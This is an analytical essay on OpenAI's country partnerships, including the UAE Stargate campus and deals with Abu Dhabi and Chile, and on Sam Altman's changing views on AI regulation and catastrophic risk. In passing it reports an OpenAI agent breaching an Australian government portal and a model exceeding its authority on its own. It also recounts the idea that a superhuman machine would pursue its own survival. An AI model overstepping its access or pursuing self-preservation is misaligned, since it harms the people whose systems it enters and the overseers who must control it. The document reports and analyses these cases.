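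The rest of the campus may look very different from the original plan. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a target and showing how close it is to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Emiratis are redrawing the campus as a network of smaller sites, some perhaps underground. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Their account is compatible with Jasmin's if the redesign affects only what comes after the first buildings.

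OpenAI presented partnership as a way for countries to gain infrastructure, jobs and control of their data. It did not mention that a data centre identified with the United States might become a military target. A government considering a similar deal would now have to budget for air defence.

### Emirati money and an Emirati ChatGPT

The UAE also invests in OpenAI and in American data centres. MGX, an Emirati technology fund that G42 helped found, was one of the first investors in Stargate in the United States. It also bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion. The White House said the UAE had promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Altman had gone to the UAE regularly for funds since 2023, and Albergotti wrote in February 2026 that Abu Dhabi could be crucial again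 as he sought another $50 billion.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser, chairs G42 and leads the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. He therefore has ties to OpenAI's construction partner, a source of its capital, and a likely user of its models for state security. Altman warned about this kind of concentrated power in 2026.

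On the day OpenAI published its localisation rules, Albergotti reported that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. It would speak the local Arabic dialect and might come with content restrictions. OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, because training a new one would cost too much. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

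One side's hopes in a negotiation are not evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, and the details were still unsettled. OpenAI said the public would keep the global version, with notices where Emirati law blocked something. But OpenAI's promise about facts may not cover a product like the government's version. That would matter a good deal if officials relied on it to brief ministers or answer citizens, though hardly at all if they used it only to draft letters.

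The relationship grew closer in November 2026, when Abu Dhabi signed four agreements after its crown prince met Altman. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes a project to translate regulations into a form AI systems can read. OpenAI's models then help officials check whether an application complies. Each assessment refers to the rule behind it, and an official makes the final decision. The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* notes that the emirate wants to become the first fully AI-native government but so far has only one pilot, on food imports.

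The other agreements involve the state oil company ADNOC, the sovereign investor Mubadala and the G42 company Inception42. The one with Inception42 is a five-year plan to spread OpenAI's technology through government, business and education. None of this is obviously repressive, and some of it, such as faster permits for imported food, has no use in monitoring dissidents. But the five-year plan covers government in general, and the announcement didn't exclude the police or the security services.

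### Should such a state be a partner?

OpenAI's strategic argument is that countries will adopt AI whatever the company does, and that it offers them an alternative to systems that a government would use to consolidate power. If the UAE builds on American technology, American firms help run the data centres, American officials can attach conditions to the chips, and OpenAI can forbid certain uses. Otherwise, the UAE might turn to China and accept no such conditions.

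G42's history gives this argument some support. The company used equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei and owned stakes in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, it agreed to remove the equipment, and in early 2024 it said it had sold the stakes. This shows that access to American technology can draw a company away from China. But it happened more than a year before OpenAI for Countries began, and the pressure came from the US government, which has control over chips that OpenAI lacks.

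The Chinese alternative was also not attractive enough in 2025 to support OpenAI's argument. China was short of chips at home, so it could not have supplied enough to fill a five-gigawatt campus abroad. It could offer good open-weight models, but the UAE can download those whether or not it works with OpenAI.

The objection to the partnership comes from OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI, which in May 2025 included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. An unelected government that rules without parties or an independent press has few internal checks on how it uses AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, published on 8 July 2026, strengthens the objection. In the accompanying principles, OpenAI says that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and "not regimes unaccountable to their populations".

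These principles cover national security work, not OpenAI for Countries itself. But in Abu Dhabi, the same man oversees both national security and OpenAI's main local partner.

OpenAI could consistently say that it sells to friendly governments of every kind because American influence is better than Chinese influence. That position is respectable and close to long-standing US foreign policy. If it instead says that it sells democratic AI, it would have to explain what makes the Emirati system democratic besides having an American supplier. The red lines on surveillance and persecution are the best available answer, but their value depends on whether OpenAI would enforce them against a government whose funds have invested in the company.

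### Market expansion and dependence

OpenAI is fairly open about the programme's commercial purpose. In January 2026 George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs it, and Chris Lehane pitched it to officials at Davos. Reuters reported that the programme would expand the reach of OpenAI's products, and that the company was exploring a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. OpenAI told governments that most countries were using far less of AI's potential than they could. It said that its heaviest users used its advanced reasoning features seven times as often as typical users. Using more AI would probably benefit these countries, and it would also increase OpenAI's sales.

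OpenAI's commercial motive doesn't make its offer bad. Estonia, for example, wanted AI in its schools and got it. The more serious criticism is that a government may find it hard to stop using OpenAI's products once officials have learned the tools and staff have built their procedures around them. This dependence adds to the power that any closed model gives its developer.

Under Chile's agreement, such dependence could begin without any spending. OpenAI says the memorandum commits neither side to invest or buy, and that the two sides will agree on specific activities separately. They will explore training for civil servants, help for start-ups and the use of AI in the science ministry's administration. Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026) adds that a joint committee should meet monthly at first and will judge success by how much time people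 feel they have saved, the quality of the service and users' satisfaction. These measures are reasonable, but none would show whether Chile could switch to another supplier.

The US government also supports the Chilean partnership, through the Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for super intelligence). OpenAI is one of the programme's anchor partners, so Chilean officials are dealing with a company that also has a role in American trade policy.

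For data centres, the evidence so far is against the dependence objection. When OpenAI stepped back in Norway, Nscale found another tenant in Microsoft, and according to Bloomberg, Google was to rent capacity at a London site that OpenAI had left open. Such buildings and chips can run any company's models. The British government had a different problem, since its partner could abandon a memorandum without apparent penalty.

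The objection is stronger for software inside government. Abu Dhabi's machine-readable rules could in principle work with another company's model, but someone would have to retest every kind of assessment before officials could trust the results. Governments can limit the problem by keeping their data and rules in formats they own, testing a second supplier regularly and having an open-weight model ready as a fallback. OpenAI's gpt-oss could even be that fallback, although it is much weaker than the company's leading models.

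Very few countries can build a frontier model themselves, and any supplier would create some dependence, so most countries have to choose how many suppliers to depend on and on what terms. OpenAI's May 2025 definition of democratic AI included free competition, so giving countries a contractual right to switch suppliers would be consistent with the programme.

### The Australian breach

Partner governments also have to trust OpenAI's systems not to do damage. In 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, breached an Australian government portal. Australia was a partner, since OpenAI had launched a national programme there in December 2025 along with its plans for the Sydney campus.

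Other governments still signed after the breach became public. Abu Dhabi concluded its four agreements at the start of November 2026, and Chile signed its memorandum about two weeks later. Chile's agreement calls for privacy and information security safeguards, and its committee will review risks, but a cautious government would have asked for such terms even without the breach.

The two governments' signatures are weak evidence that relations are undamaged. Both governments had probably been negotiating for some time, and Chile had committed to very little. Other governments may have quietly decided against a deal. The breach is more likely to affect what partners let OpenAI's agents do, since an assistant that drafts letters needs much less access to government systems than an agent that processes applications on its own.

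## How far did Altman reverse himself on regulation?

In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring AI companies to get government approval in advance would be a disaster. The two statements conflict, but Altman still accepted some regulation in 2025, and since the summer of 2026 he has moved back towards parts of his original proposal.

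### The California bill

The first serious test of his 2023 position was SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued the developer.

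On 21 August 2024, four weeks after Altman's op-ed, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. Kwon mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because their risks affect national security and a patchwork of state laws would weaken the American lead. He also said the bill would slow innovation and might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, and that a company would gain nothing by leaving California, since the bill applied to anyone who did business there.

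SB 1047 was milder than what Altman had described to the Senate, because it required no licence. The developer would have judged for itself whether a model was safe enough to release, and the state would mostly have acted afterwards. But the bill included versions of his other two proposals, safety testing before release and independent audits. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI researchers, complained that Altman kept calling for regulation and then opposed it once there was a real bill. On the same day that OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill, Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

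OpenAI could answer that it was being consistent, because Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023, not state ones. Eight days after the letter, it also made a voluntary agreement to let the US AI Safety Institute, then a new federal body, test its major models before release. The California legislature passed SB 1047 despite OpenAI's objection, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. If OpenAI had objected only to states making the rules, it would probably have asked the federal government for binding rules next.

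### What OpenAI asked the White House for

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan, a policy document that Trump had ordered in January. OpenAI now proposed that companies could choose to work with the federal government on testing their models for national security risks, and in return get relief from state laws on the security of frontier models. It complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. The proposal included no licence or compulsory test, and it gave the government no power to stop a release.

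The submission also used the race with China to support OpenAI's position on copyright. The company wanted the government to defend developers' freedom to train models on copyrighted work under "fair use", the American doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. It argued that Chinese developers would use the data regardless, so American companies would lose the race without this freedom. That may be true, but the argument also suited OpenAI, which the New York Times and many authors were suing over its training data.

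On exports, OpenAI wanted to amend the Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers but opening the top one to more countries if they committed to democratic AI, here meaning the use of AI in ways that give citizens more freedom. China and its close partners would stay in the bottom tier. OpenAI also suggested that top-tier countries should keep out Chinese chips and any Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. The company was evidently comfortable with strong government action as long as most of it applied to foreign competitors.

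A month later, Altman publicly dropped his proposal for a licensing agency. When Chris Anderson, the head of TED, reminded him of it in an onstage interview in April 2025, Altman said he had since learned more about how government works and no longer thought it was quite the right proposal. He still wanted some way to ensure that very advanced models got external safety testing, though he thought the companies might set it up themselves.

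### "I think that would be disastrous"

Altman testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025, alongside Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he called for "concrete steps" to ensure that American-led AI "prevails over an authoritarian one". The steps he described concerned infrastructure and exports, and he made no request for or against regulation.

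The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, raised the subject himself, according to the transcript in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Cruz said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations and that European standards had killed the technology industry there. He also said SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but in fact it passed both houses before Newsom vetoed it. Then he asked how harmful it would be to winning the race if America followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

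"I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied.

Cruz had made it easy to say so by describing the process as heavy-handed, which hardly anyone would defend, and by making a misleading comparison with Europe. The EU's AI Act does not require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, although it does require documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessments. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out a few minutes later that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval. Still, Altman could have distinguished a heavy-handed process from the one he had suggested in 2023, and he did not.

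Altman's reasons were about competition. He said that a company needs computing power, algorithms and data to make the best models, and that the United States would fall behind if its rules on training data were stricter than other countries' or if it could not build enough infrastructure and chips. He also argued that the country gets its influence from making the products people most want, such as iPhones. If regulation prevented that with AI, he said, "people will use a better product made from somebody else".

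Only the last point is an argument against prior approval. A government could allow generous use of training data, help companies build data centres and still check each model before its release. Altman also did not say what should happen if a company was about to release a dangerous model and there was no such check.

The effect of an approval requirement on the American lead over China would depend on what it delayed. Senators at the hearing put that lead at between two and six months. A two-month review is long by comparison, but it would hold up sales rather than research, because a developer could train its next model while the regulator examined the last one. A delay in release would still slow some improvements. Altman told Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that companies improve their products by watching how people use them for their hardest tasks, and that rivals find this advantage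 difficult to copy. He also told Schmitt about a joke at OpenAI, where people announce a great new feature and add that it is "not available in the EU". He thought a region that was always some months behind would be at a painful disadvantage.

### The rules he still accepted

Lima-Strong's introduction to the transcript wrongly says that Altman called proposals "requiring AI developers to vet their systems before rolling them out" disastrous. Cruz had asked him about government approval. A law can require a company to test its own models, or hire someone else to test them, without giving an official the power to block them.

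Accounts that say he rejected all regulation are less accurate. Early in the hearing he said that of course there would be rules and that there needed to be some guardrails. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient for now, Altman answered, "No, I think some policy is good." He added that policy could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this "as I've learned more about how the world works". As an example of what he wanted, he said that airline passengers trust a plane without testing it themselves. The example was odd, because that trust depends largely on prior approval. In the United States, an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. In 2023, Altman had himself listed air travel among the licensed industries.

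Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, described her bill with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, which concentrated on the riskiest applications of AI. She asked Altman whether he thought a risk-based approach was the best way to regulate AI without stifling innovation. "I do. That makes a lot of sense to me," he said. IBM had favored that approach in 2023, but Altman had not. His answer was brief, so it may not mean he had changed his position.

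Altman was less keen on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the witnesses whether they needed NIST to set standards for AI. The other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later explained that he was nervous about setting standards too early, but would be happy for a government body to adopt standards that the industry had worked out first.

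Altman still supported independent testing, but he had retreated from his 2023 position that the law should require it. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about evaluations by qualified outsiders, "done voluntarily". Altman called external testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process and said they had found problems that its own staff had missed. He was more willing to support legal action against deepfakes, which are fake images or recordings of real people. When Klobuchar said that people who made them had to face enforcement or damages, he answered that "we should have all of that".

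### State laws, exports and catastrophe

Altman's firmest request in 2025 was about state laws. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked how a patchwork of state laws would affect American competitiveness. He said it would be "quite bad", because OpenAI could hardly work out how to comply with 50 sets of rules, and he asked for "one federal framework that is light touch". At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation, or another form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that a single, light federal approach "sounds great to me".

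Altman endorsed preemption in general but avoided endorsing the ten-year moratorium. This distinction became important within weeks, when the Senate voted on the moratorium. Without a federal law to replace it, the moratorium would have left no rules in the areas it covered, whereas Altman had asked for one set of rules instead of fifty. But he did not say what the federal framework should contain, except that it should be light.

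His support for the export rules had also weakened since March, when OpenAI had wanted to amend them. By the time of the hearing, Trump had confirmed that he would scrap the diffusion rule, and Altman said he was glad. He accepted that there would have to be "some constraints", but he wanted the aim to be "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". OpenAI would train its models in the United States and build data centres abroad to run them.

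Altman did not name a single catastrophic risk at the hearing. In his prepared statement, he came closest by saying that AGI's capabilities would "create new risk areas", which he gave as the reason OpenAI tested its models so hard. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked him about "the singularity", the idea that AI might begin to improve itself faster than people can follow. Altman called it tremendously exciting and said it required "humility and some caution". Smith did mention pandemics, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, while explaining what buyers of American chips should not be allowed to use them for.

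### A forum and a green light

On 1 July 2026 Altman published an op-ed in the Financial Times that went well beyond anything he had told Cruz. In Al Bayan's Arabic translation, he begins by saying that he attended the G7 summit in France about two weeks earlier. ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026), a Portuguese report, quotes the op-ed's main proposal, an international forum led by the United States. The forum would set safety standards and publish impartial analysis of what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology.

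Altman also wanted the forum to oversee the laboratories, to protect against commercial pressures that could lead to a dangerous race. Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts. In May 2025 he had treated the race as a reason to keep regulation light, but he was now using it to argue for supervision of companies like his.

His plan resembles the bargain behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries accept inspections and get help with civilian nuclear power. It gives governments a practical reason to join, which his 2023 proposal mostly lacked. The June order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models had shown how much stable access was worth. But the plan's main weakness, which the order also shows, is that a country could follow every rule and still lose access if Washington changed its mind, since the United States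 would both lead the forum and control most of the models. ECO saw a tension between Altman's talk of democratising AI and the central place he gave one government. The incentive to join also weakens as Chinese open-weight models improve, because countries can download those without a forum's permission.

Eight days after the op-ed appeared, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public. It had at first limited them to selected partners because the Trump administration pressed for a staggered release. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had a green light from the US government's leadership before going ahead. Altman told CNBC that there had been a "collaborative back and forth" over several weeks with officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

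OpenAI held back a finished product, changed it at officials' request and waited for their consent. This amounted to prior approval, though no law required it. Refusing would have been a considerable risk after what had just happened to Anthropic, even if OpenAI was arguably free to do so.

Altman described the process as cooperation, and nothing disastrous followed for OpenAI, although one release is a small sample. But it was a worse way to regulate than the licensing he had proposed in 2023. A licensing agency would have had to tell companies in advance what requirements a model must meet, and a court could have reviewed its decisions. In this case, two cabinet secretaries negotiated with a chief executive, and the public did not learn what standard they had applied.

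### Mandatory rules and a slower pace

OpenAI went further on September 9th, when it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry had to "pace the frontier", or deliberately slow work on the most capable models, and Altman agreed with him.

Altman then set out his position in a long post on X. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and was "excited by ideas like independent auditors". He didn't think companies should wait for the framework, or that they first needed an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. He saw a clear need for government help only in international coordination.

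Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping. *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He accepted that the necessary precautions would take time and money, and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In 2025 he had told Lummis that he did not think slowing down was in anyone's interest. Trump still held a similar view, telling reporters that the United States could have some guardrails but had to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins".

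The post also addressed how to show that a model is safe to train before training it, which Altman's 2023 proposal had left open. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence, before any large run of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) Altman said that older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and that the industry needed to pay more attention to development. A regulator could easily adopt the same method, but for now OpenAI both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough.

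A week later, OpenAI called for a global coalition on AI safety, again led by the United States (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). The call coincided, perhaps deliberately, with that week's meeting of the UN General Assembly. The White House responded on 29 September with a voluntary accord. Altman told Vanity Fair that the accord was "much better than nothing" but that more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*).

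### The Politico interview

By October Altman's requests sounded so much like Anthropic's that Politico asked him what still separated them. He said the gap was large. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, summarises his view that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. He would not leave the technology to one San Francisco laboratory, even if doing so prevented every big hack, scam and misuse. *Светът трябва да приеме, че ще се случват и лоши неща* (Vesti.bg, 2026), a Bulgarian version of Politico's story, reports that he made an exception for truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI.

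Altman was most specific about licences. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese translation of the interview, reports that he supported limits and tests for frontier models but firmly opposed testing restrictions or licences for models a generation or two behind, even if some bad things happened as a result. He did not want precautions against a catastrophe at the frontier to slow down everyone else.

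This position probably doesn't separate Altman from Anthropic. The company told Politico that its regulatory proposals apply only to the most advanced models, and Amodei had said in August that it tries to write proposals that burden the leading companies and help their smaller competitors. The position also sounds very close to Altman's own in 2023, when he wanted to spare small companies and open-source projects.

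One important difference is that Altman's 2023 threshold was absolute. A model that could help someone create a new biological agent would have needed a licence even after its developer or a rival built something better. Under a threshold that moves with the frontier, the same model becomes exempt within a year or so, though it is just as capable. By then, more people will be able to build or download such a model.

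The best argument for a moving threshold is that society adapts. While a model is at the frontier, testers discover what it can do, and software companies and health authorities can prepare before weaker developers catch up. This works reasonably well for cyberattacks, since a company can fix a flaw once someone finds it, but much less well for biological weapons, because a year is rarely long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Altman's exception for catastrophic risks seems to require an absolute threshold for at least a few capabilities.

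Asked whether OpenAI should have unlimited liability when a model exceeds its authority on its own, Altman said he was not a lawyer but thought the industry would need a new liability framework, written by policymakers, for what models do during training. He was more guarded about outside scrutiny. When the interviewer brought up reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for giving confidential information to an outside organisation, he would not discuss individuals. He said that OpenAI supported third-party testing but that people had to honour confidentiality agreements. Both aims are reasonable, but an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish a worrying result is not fully independent of it.

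His remarks on export controls matter for the international body he wants. In 2023 he thought American power over advanced chips would make global rules workable. He has now told Politico that current controls reflect Cold War thinking because they treat chips like uranium centrifuges, even though a company can train a model in one country and send the weights to another over a cable. He is right that inspectors can't stop weights at a border, but they could still track the computing power used for training, as OpenAI itself proposed in 2023.

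### Three endgames

That month Altman also discussed international control with his staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that he went through three proposals for developing AI safely that people in the industry had discussed. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026) gives more detail from the same report, which relied on two people who knew what he said.

The first proposal was a body like the IAEA that would inspect the most advanced developers and impose safety limits once their models crossed a threshold. The second was to merge the leading laboratories, which he called the Demis plan, presumably after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. OpenAI had suggested a similar merger in its May 2023 post on superintelligence. The third was for one company to get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. He named it after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known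 for warning that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The Information's headline describes it as a firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

Altman preferred the first plan and rejected the third, which would have produced the concentration of power he had been warning about. He hoped to settle on a direction within a year. He also told employees that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors while it waited for everyone to coordinate. That is hard to reconcile with his post a month earlier, in which he argued that pacing was worthwhile despite its drawbacks and that companies should not wait for governments. The two positions are consistent only if OpenAI slows down about as much as its rivals do, which someone would have to verify.

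At the time, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were setting up a standards body for frontier AI, which they expected to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Huxiu, they disagreed about whether the body should test models itself or leave testing to others. The project follows Altman's 2025 advice to the Senate that the industry should work out standards before a government adopts them.

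### Political money

Political spending by OpenAI's leaders is also evidence of their views on regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, with more than $100 million in commitments. The group said it raised $125 million that year. It advocates a single, permissive national policy on AI and opposes candidates who support strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers.

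Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million. He and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. According to Huxiu's translation of the Politico interview, Brockman later apologised to OpenAI's staff on Slack for the donation to Leading the Future, which he called a bad distraction, and stopped giving. Altman said he had not read the message closely.

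Altman gave $1 million of his own money to Trump's inaugural fund after the 2024 election. He later told Politico that he no longer donates to any political candidate, because AI is now at the centre of politics and OpenAI increasingly works with the public sector. He also said that the industry's spending in general was clearly not working, a remark that InoSMI used as the headline for its Russian translation of a second Politico article. He argued that money would not make the public trust AI and that too many people in the industry did not listen to other people's worries. He said he did not know how to end the arms race in donations and had no power to do so.

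Anthropic was part of that arms race. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman, unlike Anthropic, gave as an individual, so it would be wrong to treat his donations as OpenAI's policy, though he can hardly have expected people to ignore that he is its president.

By October, OpenAI was backing roughly the kind of laws that its president had donated to a super PAC to fight. Vesti.bg reports that the company followed Anthropic in supporting new state laws with stricter safety requirements than it had backed before, and calls this a quiet reversal of its earlier strategy in the states. OpenAI's lobbyists also supported a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading AI companies to take in external safety evaluators.

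### The three positions compared

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A federal agency to grant and revoke licences above a capability threshold | Dropped in April | Opposed for models behind the frontier; no reported return to the agency |
| Prior approval | Implied, since models had to pass tests before deployment | "Disastrous" | Accepted informally for GPT-5.6 |
| Testing | Compulsory tests and independent audits | External testing, on a voluntary basis | Tests at the frontier; support for auditors and for evaluators inside companies |
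| State laws | Not part of his proposals, which were federal | One light federal framework instead of 50 sets of rules | Support for some stricter state laws, and for mandatory national rules |
| International body | An authority that could inspect developers and restrict deployment | None proposed at the hearing; the world should use American technology | A US-led forum to oversee laboratories; a preference for something like the IAEA |

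Altman's position on an international body is the most stable of the five. He kept the idea in his 2024 op-ed, said little about it in the 2025 hearing, and returned to it in 2026. The main change is that in his proposal the United States now leads the body and uses access to its models to attract members.

Altman backed away from his support for testing and later returned to it. The House proposal that OpenAI supports may go further than the audits he suggested in 2023, because evaluators inside a company could watch a model's development as well as examine the result. The company did reverse itself on state laws, but towards more regulation. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, asked for relief from state rules in 2025 and supported some of them in 2026.

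The charge of reversal is fair on prior approval and licensing. In 2023 Altman proposed a system that would have let a government agency refuse a release, and in 2025 he condemned the idea without mentioning that he had proposed it. He has since accepted an informal version of it, but he has not again asked for a domestic regulator with legal power to keep an OpenAI model off the market. Auditors, evaluators and safety cases can produce evidence that a model is dangerous, but OpenAI decides how to respond unless the law requires otherwise.

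## What became of his warnings about catastrophe?

Before he ran an AI company, Altman warned that AI might kill everyone. In February 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, he wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to come but less likely to kill every human. He considered a machine more likely to be indifferent to people than evil, and to wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill. He added that the machine's own survival would be a useful step towards many goals, and that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

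Altman proposed his remedy in the first week of March, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). *Machine intelligence, part 2* called for every government to regulate the development of such systems and said the United States would need a new agency to do it. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, they might have to work only on computers with no network connection, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement. Altman was not very optimistic that these rules would stop more than accidental errors. He also wanted the law to require that the first superhuman system harm nobody, watch for others like it, and otherwise do nothing, though he admitted no one knew how to build such a system.

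The same post contains an early form of the race argument. Altman wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because he thought a great deal would depend on the first superhuman system. But he didn't treat competition as a reason to avoid rules. Some people feared that regulation would push development abroad, but he thought a little regulation was unlikely to overcome the "huge head start" of American companies.

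### From extinction to "new risk areas"

Altman still warned of catastrophe in May 2023. He told the Senate that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong", through misuse or loss of control. The same month, in remarks quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (2023), he said the world should treat the largest systems at least as seriously as nuclear material.

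On 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists as signatories Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and two of the field's most honoured scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement gives no cause of extinction and no remedy, which probably made it easier for people with different fears to sign. Altman's own remedies were the licensing agency and international authority he had proposed earlier that month.

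Fourteen months later, Altman's 2024 op-ed, *Who will control the future of AI?*, presented the danger as authoritarian governments using AI to spy on people and attack other countries. It did not mention extinction or a system that its own makers cannot control. In the closing lines, Altman wrote that nobody could minimise AI's risks without working to make the democratic vision prevail. He now treated an American lead as a condition of safety, but he did not explain how it would help with the danger he had described in 2015.

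In 2015, Altman thought that superhuman AI was probably decades away and that a good outcome was possible but "not the default case". By the time of his written testimony in May 2025, he was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's term. He mentioned its "new risk areas" without naming any, and he expected the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". The two forecasts are not strictly comparable, because AGI is a lower bar than superhuman intelligence, but he had become much calmer as the technology came closer.

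The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *A live look at the Senate AI hearing* (2025) that the hearing included almost no mention of catastrophic risks and none of existential ones. Altman still used such language elsewhere. A month after the hearing, he wrote on his personal blog that "the takeoff has started", a line quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*. "Takeoff" is the field's word for a period in which AI improves very quickly. Platformer reported that, on a podcast that year, he compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking "what have we done?"

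### New Delhi and after

Altman gave his fullest recent account of the dangers at an AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He warned that centralising the technology "in one company or country could lead to ruin", and said some people wanted "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer". Metro Vaartha's *I share concerns about concentrated AI power* reports that when a reporter asked him about concentrated power, he called it "disastrously bad" even in the name of safety. He did not exempt the United States, which in 2024 he had wanted to keep in the lead.

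In New Delhi, Altman proposed three remedies: wide access to AI, a body like the IAEA that could respond quickly, and what he called resilience, meaning that society as a whole prepares for harm. His example of such harm was a freely available biological model that helps someone create a pathogen. He also said regulation and safeguards were needed "urgently".

Altman said that work on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system do what people intend, had to continue. But one of his open questions shows how far his attention had moved since 2015, when he feared a system that obeyed no one. In the captions on Dailymotion, he says that nobody yet knows how to think about a superintelligence "being aligned with dictators in totalitarian countries". The danger in that case comes from the person controlling a system that works as intended.

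In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Altman wrote that day that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer replied that Altman and other chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms, so they could hardly be surprised that the public believed them. Two weeks later Altman published *Our principles*, in which he promised to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" (quoted in Shubham, 2026, *"AI should not concentrate power in a few hands," says Sam Altman*).

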